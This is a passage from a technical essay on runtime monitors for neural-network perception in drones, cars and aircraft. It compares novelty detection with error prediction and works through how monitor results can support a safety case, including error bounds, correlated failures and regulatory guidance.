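The monitor caught 76% of the errors and rarely rejected a correct prediction, but it prevented only half of the accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. That half was probably four of eight crashes, so the true share of accidents prevented could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

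Driving time falls because a flag stops the car and ends the run, so a single false alarm loses all the remaining frames. If false alarms occurred independently in 6.5% of frames, the car would drive for only about 15 of the 220 frames on average before the first one. A gentler response, such as slowing down until the next frame, might have preserved much more driving time with the same monitor.

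Some detection errors in this test cannot cause harm. If the detector misses a pedestrian on the far pavement or draws a box around nothing there, the error score goes down, but the car behaves as it would have with a correct detection. A false alarm can even help, because the monitor treats a box that suddenly appears in front of the car as a sign of a "ghost" detection, and in this scenario a real pedestrian suddenly appears. Flagging that correct detection would count as a mistake under the error score, but it would make the car brake when it should.

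In the simulation, the car stops from one frame to the next, so the simulation can't show whether a correct detection or a justified flag comes too late. At 50 km/h, a real car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres and 1.7 seconds to stop. If the detector first detects a pedestrian at eight metres, the car will hit them even if every label is correct.

### Landing a drone

*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) tested monitors on a drone that has to find a place to land in a city. A network labels every pixel of a photograph taken from about 50 metres up, using classes such as road, building, tree and low vegetation. The system then looks for circular zones without roads, buildings or cars and ranks them by hazard. The monitor checks the least hazardous zone first and moves to the next if it rejects that one.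 If it rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute where it is.

Some wrong labels have much worse consequences than others. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021), an earlier safety analysis by the same researchers, identifies busy roads as the main danger because a drone that falls on one can cause a fatal accident. The system allows people in a landing zone because the drone descends by parachute, so labelling a person as a tree still leads to the correct decision to permit the zone. Labelling a road as low vegetation, however, can send the drone into traffic.

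The basic monitor runs the network again on a full-resolution patch around the candidate zone. A stricter version also rejects the zone if the network is undecided between a safe and an unsafe label. Neither compares activations with a recorded region. The tests used 70 photographs, unaltered and with five kinds of corruption. This table gives the results for four of the six conditions:

| Photographs | Monitor | Unsafe zones rejected | Safe zones rejected | Safety gain |
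|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | basic | 81.6% | 10.5% | 0.144 |
| Unaltered | stricter | 89.6% | 18.7% | 0.122 |
| Shifted pixels | basic | 69.5% | 14.1% | 0.134 |
| Shifted pixels | stricter | 80.8% | 25.4% | 0.053 |
| Motion blur | basic | 94.1% | 50.5% | 0.026 |
| Changed brightness | basic | 86.3% | 16.5% | 0.144 |
| Changed brightness | stricter | 93.0% | 25.1% | 0.164 |

The stricter monitor always caught more unsafe zones, but it improved safety only when the brightness had changed. With shifted pixels, it lost more than half of the safety gain. If the monitor rejects a safe zone, the drone may have to use a worse one or open its parachute above a road. A false alarm in this system therefore reduces safety as well as availability. This is clearest with motion blur, where the basic monitor had its highest recall but its lowest safety gain.

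Across all 420 photographs in Guérin and colleagues' paper on the three measures, the basic monitor rejected 80.5% of the unsafe zones but removed only about a third of the hazard (0.108 out of 0.320).

In the drone experiment, running the network on the whole photograph at full resolution would give good labels but take about a minute, which the researchers considered far too slow for an emergency. They therefore shrank the photograph and used full resolution only for the monitor's patches, which added about two seconds on unaltered photographs. They also tried running the network on each patch ten times with random parts switched off, to measure its uncertainty. This raised the added time to about 35 seconds without catching any more unsafe zones in the unaltered photographs. The safety gain does not account for the delay, although the researchers note that a slow decision can itself lead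 to a collision or a loss of power.

### Predicting crashes and lane departures

There is often no single correct angle for a steering network to output. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) therefore evaluate the whole system rather than score individual outputs. They define a misbehaviour as a failure of the system to meet its requirements because of the network's outputs, and they count how often the car collides or leaves the road.

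SelfOracle is a reconstruction monitor trained on camera images from normal driving, and it uses no activations. Its developers fit a probability distribution to the reconstruction errors on these images and choose a threshold that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms. They also track the errors over several frames, because a warning is useful only if it comes before the crash.

In 72 runs of the Udacity driving simulator with added rain, snow or darkness, SelfOracle predicted 77% of the crashes and road departures, up to six seconds ahead. A novelty monitor can therefore predict harm well when unfamiliar conditions cause it. The result is weaker evidence about failures on a clear day, because the researchers created the dangerous conditions by changing the weather and the light.

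The false-alarm rate of 1% was measured only in normal driving, so it doesn't include alarms in rain that the car would have driven through safely. In one example, the car drifts from the centre of the road in light rain but doesn't crash or leave the road, which it does only in heavy rain at night. The longest warning was six seconds, and a driver who has to take over may not be able to use a much shorter one.

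*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) uses "safety gain" for a monitor's error recall, the share of large steering errors that it predicts. The choice of target matters because a large steering error may do no harm on a wide, empty road, while a series of small errors can take a car off a narrow one.

Later monitors also use information from inside the driving network. ThirdEye uses attention maps, which indicate which parts of the image influenced the network, and raises an alarm when these maps look unusual. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses ThirdEye and SelfOracle as baselines. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) applies this kind of misbehaviour prediction to testing driving systems.

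### Do the activations add anything?

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, compared novelty detection with trained error detection on VAD, a network that turns camera images into a planned path for the next three seconds. They used recorded drives, so the plans never affected the car. They counted a plan as a failure if it averaged more than two metres from the human driver's path or would have caused a collision that the driver's path avoided. The plans failed in 31% of 5,119 frames.

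Novelty predicted these failures at close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.500 using activations from the front camera and 0.526 using those from the network's bird's-eye view of the scene. A monitor trained to predict failures from activations in the planning stage reached 0.844. But a monitor that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path, with no activations, reached 0.900. Adding the activations gave 0.890.

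The comparison is partly unfair, because the distance between two paths is easier to predict when one of them is known. Advani and colleagues therefore also tested for outcomes that depend on the surroundings, about which the monitor without activations had no direct information:

| Information used | Passes within 1 m of a road user | Touches the road boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Planning activations | 0.705 | 0.780 |
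| Motion, command and planned path | 0.703 | 0.818 |
| Both | – | 0.802 |

The activations again brought no measurable improvement. Novelty did better on a second task, in which another network draws a map of the lanes. Its best AUROC for detecting large errors in the map was 0.729, but a trained monitor on the activations reached 0.780 and one that used only the map reached 0.825. Advani and colleagues tested two networks with fairly simple monitors, so activations may prove more useful elsewhere. An engineer can test this by adding activations to a monitor that already uses the system's outputs and checking whether it predicts failures better.

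The definition of failure also changed how many plans looked dangerous. After three seconds, 79% of the plans that could be compared were more than a metre ahead of or behind the human driver, often only because their speeds differed. About 32% were more than a metre to one side. In 15% of frames, the plan touched the road boundary where the driver's path did not, and in 13% it came within a metre of another road user.

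## What a flag or an acceptance lets a safety argument conclude

A planned path more than a metre from the human driver's may be an error without endangering anyone. An engineer who relies on a monitor therefore has to state in the safety case what the monitor's outputs mean. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

The table lists four claims a safety case might make. Each is more useful than the one above it and needs evidence that the one above does not.

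| What a flag may mean | What an acceptance may mean | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The activations are outside the recorded region | The activations are inside it | A check of the monitor's code and stored region |
| The input is unlike the training data | The input resembles the training data | Tests of how well the watched layer separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs |
| The prediction is probably wrong | The prediction is very probably right | Labelled predictions from operating conditions |
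| The system is in danger | The system can safely act on the prediction | A hazard analysis and tests of the whole system |

### From unusual activations to danger

Before the system enters service, engineers can establish almost completely that a flag means the activations are outside the recorded region. A box monitor makes two comparisons per neuron for each box, and reviewers can inspect that code or verify it formally. They can also replay every recorded input through the finished system, which should produce no flags. The replay has to use the vehicle's computer and the network version that goes into service, because compressing or retraining a network changes its activations.

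Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a component "perfect" if it will never fail at its task, and "possibly perfect" if it is simple enough to make that claim credible. A box monitor is possibly perfect if its only task is to compare activations with stored bounds. The result indicates events in the world better for some inputs than for others, so Littlewood and Rushby treat this as a question of reliability, which engineers have to measure.

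The probability that a flagged input is unlike the training data depends partly on how often unfamiliar inputs occur. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of unfamiliar inputs and 2% of familiar ones. If one input in ten is unfamiliar, 82% of flagged inputs will be unfamiliar. If one in a hundred is unfamiliar, only 29% will be. The 80% detection rate depends on which unfamiliar inputs the tester chose and on whether the monitored layer's activations separate them from familiar ones.

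The claim that a flagged prediction is probably wrong requires a flag precision above one half in operation. Let $p$ be the network's error rate, $R$ the error recall and $F$ the share of correct predictions that the monitor flags. Then

$$\text{flag precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F},$$

which exceeds one half only if $p > F/(R+F)$. For the on/off monitor on MNIST digits at $\gamma = 0$, $R$ was 69% and $F$ was 6.9%, so the network's error rate would have to exceed 9%. It was 1.19%, and about nine out of ten flagged predictions were correct.

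An engineer may still have good reason to reject flagged predictions. Under Chow's rule, rejecting a prediction is worthwhile when its probability of error exceeds the rejection cost $c$, so at $c = 0.05$ a flag precision of 10.7% is enough. The engineer can then claim in the safety case that flagged predictions are too unreliable to use, but not that they are probably wrong.

These figures also come from one network in one setting. Guérin and colleagues warn that the same monitoring method may perform differently with another network or in another operating domain. They add that a developer needs a strong justification for calling a test set representative.

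Engineers judge whether a flag means danger through hazard analysis, in which they work out how the system could cause harm. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not collide with people. Its engineers can turn this objective into a rule that compares the braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. A car that should stop for pedestrians but only slow down for moving vehicles must tell the two apart, which neither a laser nor a simple rule on camera pixels can do. Rules about neuron values have the same problem. Dario and colleagues call them opaque and uninformative for system safety, because nobody can derive from a hazard analysis that neuron 17 should stay below 0.52.

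Littlewood and Rushby describe an accident investigation in which a monitor misclassified a real emergency as an equipment fault. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, the monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data bus had failed. The aircraft was in a succession of stalls and really was rolling that fast. The alarm triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as its designers specified, so better code would not have helped.

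They recommend monitoring properties that come directly from the safety case. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. A separate unit could warn of low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel-control computers had failed. A monitor that checked how fuel was distributed among the tanks could have raised the alarm much earlier, and would probably have caused few false alarms.

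*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) proposes a monitor trained to predict the safety risk of the network's output directly from the network's inputs. If the predicted risk is significant, the system can switch to a backup or restrict its operation, and engineers consider whether the safety case still holds.

### Bounding the errors that the monitor accepts

A monitor can be useful even if half its flags are false alarms, but few systems could tolerate a 50% error rate among the predictions it accepts. A safety case therefore usually needs an upper bound on how often accepted predictions are wrong.

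Suppose an engineer labels $n$ accepted inputs and finds that the network was right on all of them. If the true accepted-error rate were $p$, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 labelled cases without an error. One error raises the requirement to about 47,400 cases, and two errors raise it to about 63,000. Only accepted inputs count, so if the monitor flags 8% of inputs, the engineer needs about 32,600 inputs to get 30,000 accepted ones.

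A system that meets the requirement can easily fail this test. If the true error rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, the chance of seeing no errors in 30,000 cases is 22%. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. At its strictest setting, the MNIST monitor accepted 37 errors among 9,234 predictions, which gives an upper bound of 0.53% on its error rate, more than fifty times the permitted rate.

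Labels also have to be very accurate. Mislabeling one image in 1,000 produces about 30 apparent errors in 30,000 cases, and someone has to check each of them. A wrong label can also hide a real error if it happens to match a wrong prediction.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. A camera that takes ten images per second takes 30,000 in 50 minutes, but consecutive images are nearly the same, so a network that is right about one is likely to be right about the next. Dario and colleagues kept all images of a runway together when they split their data for training and validation, because images of the same runway are too similar. If a monitored detector made no accepted errors on their 2,212 test images of 79 runways, treating the images as independent would give an upper bound of about 0.14% on the error rate. Treating each runway as one case would give an upper bound of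 3.7% on the share of runways where such a set of images produces an accepted error.

The cases must also represent the inputs the system will meet. Suppose a monitor accepts 98% of inputs on clear days, and 0.005% of the accepted predictions are wrong. In fog, it accepts 60%, and 1% of those are wrong. If 0.1% of inputs are foggy, the overall accepted-error rate is 0.0056%, which meets the 1-in-10,000 requirement. If 5% are foggy, the rate is 0.036%, more than three times the limit, although neither the network nor the monitor has changed.

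Inputs from new classes use up the permitted errors even faster, because every one the monitor accepts is an error. If the monitor catches 80% of them, the system reaches the limit when one input in 2,000 comes from a new class, even if it makes no other errors.

Flags can help detect a change in the mix of inputs. Cheng and colleagues suggest that frequent unseen patterns could indicate to developers that the data have shifted and the network may need an update. Their MNIST monitor flagged 0.6% of held-out images at $\gamma = 2$, so 10,000 similar images should produce about 60 flags, with a standard deviation of about eight. If the monitor flagged 120, the inputs would almost certainly have changed, and the old bound would no longer apply. An unchanged number of flags is weaker evidence that the inputs are still the same, because new inputs may fall inside the recorded region.

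Some industries require much lower failure rates than 1 in 10,000. Valentin and colleagues cite a target for transport aircraft of no more than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. Littlewood and Rushby explain such a figure using a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which accumulates about $10^7$ hours. With ten systems that could each fail catastrophically in ten ways, each of the hundred kinds of failure can occur at most about once in $10^9$ hours if the fleet is to avoid them all. By the $3/n$ rule, demonstrating this rate by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 300 fleet lifetimes. Engineers would therefore like to reach such rates by multiplying two less demanding ones.

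### Why the two failure rates do not multiply

If a network is wrong on one input in 1,000 and its monitor misses one error in 1,000, it seems that only one input in a million leads to an accepted error. This is correct if the monitor's miss rate comes from the errors that this network makes in operation:

$$P(\text{wrong and accepted}) = P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{wrong}).$$

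But measuring that miss rate to 1 in 1,000 takes thousands of the network's own errors, which are rare. Multiplying by a miss rate from another test does not replace that measurement.

Littlewood and Rushby explain why we can't simply multiply the failure probabilities of two channels, such as two independent mechanisms that can each shut down a reactor. If each channel fails on one demand in 1,000, both will generally fail together on more than one demand in a million. Some demands are harder than others, so when one channel fails, the demand is more likely to be a hard one, and the other channel is more likely to fail too.

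The same applies to a network and its monitor. In this invented example, the third column of figures gives the probability that the monitor would accept a wrong label. A developer could estimate this probability by attaching false labels to randomly chosen images and measuring the fraction the monitor accepts.

| Inputs | Share | Network wrong | Monitor accepts a wrong label | Wrong and accepted |
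|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.005% |
| Hard | 1% | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| All | 100% | 0.50% | 5.75% | 0.325% |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.50% × 5.75% = 0.029%. The true rate, 0.325%, is eleven times higher. In general, if $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ are the two failure probabilities on an input $x$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[a(x)\,b(x)] = \mathbb{E}[a(x)]\;\mathbb{E}[b(x)] + \operatorname{Cov}(a, b),$$

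and the covariance is positive when the two tend to fail on the same inputs.

An activation monitor can fail on the same inputs as its network because both learn from the same data. Where cyclists and pedestrians look alike, the network confuses them, and the recorded region for "pedestrian" covers activations that cyclists also produce. Wrong training labels have a similar effect. If annotators marked scooter riders as pedestrians, the network learns this mistake. The engineer then counts those images as correctly classified and records their activations, so the monitor accepts the mistake too. The monitor also cannot use information the network has discarded.

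Littlewood and Rushby found a special case in which a product is valid. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the main channel fails on a demand, and let $p_B$ be the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning that it would ever fail to catch such a failure. The monitor can only miss a failure if it is imperfect, so

$$P(\text{A fails and B misses it}) \le P(\text{A fails and B is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B.$$

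The two events on the right are independent because whether the monitor has a design fault does not change from one demand to the next. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its engineers claimed only that it would fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup is a simple hard-wired system that could plausibly have no design faults. If an assessor puts the probability of such a fault at 1 in 1,000, the probability that both systems fail on a given demand is at most one in a million.

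This result does not help an activation monitor that has to catch wrong predictions. A perfect monitor would catch every error, so one miss during testing proves the monitor imperfect. Then $p_B = 1$, and the bound equals the network's error rate. The monitor may compare numbers with stored bounds perfectly, but the product requires it to detect failures perfectly.

Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for failures of the parts that a monitor shares with the system it checks. An activation monitor shares the camera and every network layer up to the one it reads, so this term could be large.

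An assessor's doubts about the two components can also be correlated. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the development team was careful, with $p_A = 0.0001$ and $p_B = 0.001$, or careless, with $p_A = 0.01$ and $p_B = 0.1$. Multiplying the average values gives 0.00026, but the average of the products is 0.0005, about twice as much. Littlewood and Povyakalo develop cautious ways to handle such beliefs in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

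A monitor's miss rate can depend on the network it monitors, even if the monitor has no learned components and uses its own sensor. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this in the CARLA driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, while a conventional program used laser measurements to detect obstacles and brake. The researchers saved the network at five stages of its training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios. They recorded each drive without the monitor, then replayed it and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before a crash, so the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them.

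These are the results for two of the five versions:

| Network version and traffic | Crashes per km, no monitor | Crashes prevented | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, normal traffic | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Later, normal traffic | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Earlier, twice as many vehicles | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Later, twice as many vehicles | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The later network was safer than the earlier one when driving alone, but less safe when combined with the monitor. Further training had mostly removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, and the remaining ones were harder for it to prevent. In traffic with twice as many vehicles, the crash rate of the network alone fell by 26%, while that of the car with the monitor rose by 18%. An engineer who assumed that the monitor still prevented the same share of crashes would have predicted an average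 of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across all traffic conditions, 39% below the actual rate of 0.174.

Terrosi and colleagues stress that their simulated car was very unsafe and that the experiment cannot show how common this effect is. The experiment does show that a safety case cannot rule the effect out, so developers need to test the network and monitor together after every change to the network. Developers who use an activation monitor already have to rebuild its recorded region after retraining, and the error recall they measured with the old region no longer applies.

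### A contract between perception and planning

Engineers can divide a safety case between components using assume-guarantee contracts. Each component guarantees something about its output if certain assumptions hold, and the next component can rely on that guarantee. For a network with a monitor, the contract might be that the perception error stays below $e$ whenever the monitor accepts.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to a stationary vehicle ahead. Write $d$ for the true distance and $\hat d$ for the estimate. The contract is

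$$\text{monitor accepts} \;\Rightarrow\; |\hat d - d| < e, \qquad e = 2 \text{ m}.$$

The car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 10 + 25 = 35 metres to stop. The camera takes ten images per second, so the car moves two metres between images. The planning software therefore brakes if the estimate is at most 35 + 2 + 2 = 39 metres, or whenever the monitor raises a flag.

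If the contract holds and the car starts far enough away, it always stops in time. Whenever the monitor accepts an estimate above 39 metres, the true distance is more than 37 metres, and it is still more than 35 metres when the next image arrives. If the monitor then raises a flag or the new estimate is low, the car has enough room to stop. If the monitor accepts another estimate above 39 metres, the same reasoning applies. The argument holds whether or not any image is novel.

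Tests can only show that violations of the contract are rare. At ten images per second, a rate of 1 in 10,000 allows 3.6 violations per hour of accepted images. The planner therefore has to tolerate an occasional bad estimate, perhaps by comparing several images before it decides not to brake. Comparing images works only if errors do not persist from one image to the next, which the engineer also has to test.

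Now suppose the developers tested the monitor only on novelty detection, and it made no errors. They can conclude that every accepted image is familiar, but the planner needs an estimate accurate to within two metres. The developers must also show that the network's estimates are that accurate on familiar images, which no novelty test of the monitor can establish.

If the network is off by more than two metres on 1.5% of familiar images, the monitor accepts all of these errors. That rate is 150 times the permitted 1 in 10,000. For example, low sun on a white lorry might make the network overestimate the distance by ten metres. The monitor would accept the estimate, as its developers intended, because the training data contained many such scenes. The estimate would fall to 39 metres only when the lorry was 29 metres away. The car would travel 10 metres before the brakes took effect, leaving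 19 metres to stop, and would hit the lorry at about 35 km/h.

Novelty results can still support part of the contract. The accepted-error rate obeys

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{accepted}) \le P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid \text{accepted}) + P(\text{error} \mid \text{familiar, accepted}).$$

If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the monitor misses 5% of those, the first term is about 0.00005. That leaves 0.00005 for errors on familiar inputs. Demonstrating an error rate that low takes about 60,000 labelled cases without an error. Before the system goes into operation, the developers must also estimate how often it will receive unfamiliar inputs.

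### Rejecting inputs that no evidence covers

A defender of novelty detection can reply that a flag need not predict an error. The test results in a safety case cover only the conditions that the developers tested, so if they never tested the network in fog, they don't know how often it is right in fog. The monitor should then reject a foggy image even if the network labels it correctly, because the safety case contains no evidence that the label can be trusted.

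Dario and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the operational design domain, the conditions engineers designed the system for. A network may answer correctly outside this domain, but they exclude such cases from the model scope because the network should never receive those inputs.

Decision theory supports this reply when the engineer wants to guard against the worst case. Without evidence, the probability of an error could be as high as 1, so the worst expected loss from accepting is 1. The loss from rejecting is $c$, which is lower.

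The same reasoning also shows when the engineer should stop rejecting predictions. If the network labels $n$ representative foggy images without a mistake, the upper bound on its error rate in fog is about $3/n$. At $c = 0.01$, 300 images are enough to justify accepting predictions in that kind of fog. The precautionary argument therefore applies only to untested conditions. Once the engineer has test results, the decision should depend on the error rate, as it did for the brightened photographs.

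The argument also depends on rejection being safe. A car in slow traffic can usually brake safely, but an unnecessary alarm endangered Flight 903 and can endanger the landing drone. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat an unnecessary alarm as a type of system failure that causes its own harm. If that harm is close to the harm from an accepted error, a lack of evidence is no longer a good reason to reject.

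Precaution justifies rejecting untested conditions, but an activation monitor recognises them only indirectly. At $\gamma = 0$, the MNIST monitor flagged 684 ordinary held-out digits that the network had classified correctly. These digits came from the same source as the test evidence, so the flags are false alarms even when the monitor is used as a precaution against untested conditions.

Checking the operating conditions directly avoids this problem when other sensors can measure them. Dario and colleagues point out that such checks are usually fixed rules, which engineers can verify and certify. The rules may also exclude inputs that an activation monitor would classify as familiar. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in their runway collection, about 64%, met the operating conditions they had specified, and they removed the rest before training. Otherwise, the recorded region would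 have included activations from conditions in which the system was not supposed to operate.

Precaution can justify a flag, but it provides no support for an acceptance. The white lorry in low sun was familiar, and the developers may have tested thousands of similar images. They could have learned of the danger only from the error rate on those images.

### What standards and guidance ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper for systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). According to Valentin and colleagues, the guidance lists three things to monitor during operation: the network's input, its output and the system's internal "situation representation".

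This list divides monitors by what they read, so an engineer could test a monitor of the internal representation for either novelty or error. Valentin and colleagues propose their activation monitor as a way to meet the third objective, although their test did not measure errors on visible runways. They also take "situation representation" to mean the activations in a hidden layer, which is an interpretation, since the objectives they cite for it carry the code for human factors.

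*CoDANN II*, an earlier report by the agency and the company Daedalean, comes closer to separating the two targets. Its safety assessment chapter covers out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty estimation in different sections.

The operational design domain is central to EASA's approach. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that developers must define this domain for the machine-learning component and use it to select, collect and prepare their data. This gives the precautionary argument a firm basis, because the domain determines which conditions the evidence should cover. Defining the domain does not bound the errors that remain inside it.

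These documents are guidance, and binding rules are still in preparation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. The comment period closed in March 2026, and the agency had not yet responded to the comments. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026 the agency released a new version of its concept paper, which adds Level 3 systems ("advanced automation") and techniques such as reinforcement learning.

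ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. In slides from February 2024, before its publication, Bondavalli (2024) listed questions the specification raised, including which safety metrics developers should measure and what numerical acceptance criteria they should meet. The slides listed changes in the environment separately from errors that remain because a network generalises poorly, a distinction close to that between novelty and error. Bondavalli also warned that a confidence score does not necessarily indicate the probability of a correct answer.

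Two other frameworks start from the safety case. AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine-learning components, derives the component's safety requirements from the hazards of the whole system. A developer who follows it would have to explain which hazard a monitor reduces, and could not do so with a novelty score alone. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, calls for developers to keep checking the safety case in operation using safety performance indicators. The accepted-error rate in a labelled sample of recent drives would be a suitable indicator for the contract with the planner. The share of inputs that the monitor flags is much easier to collect, but it can only indicate that the inputs have changed.
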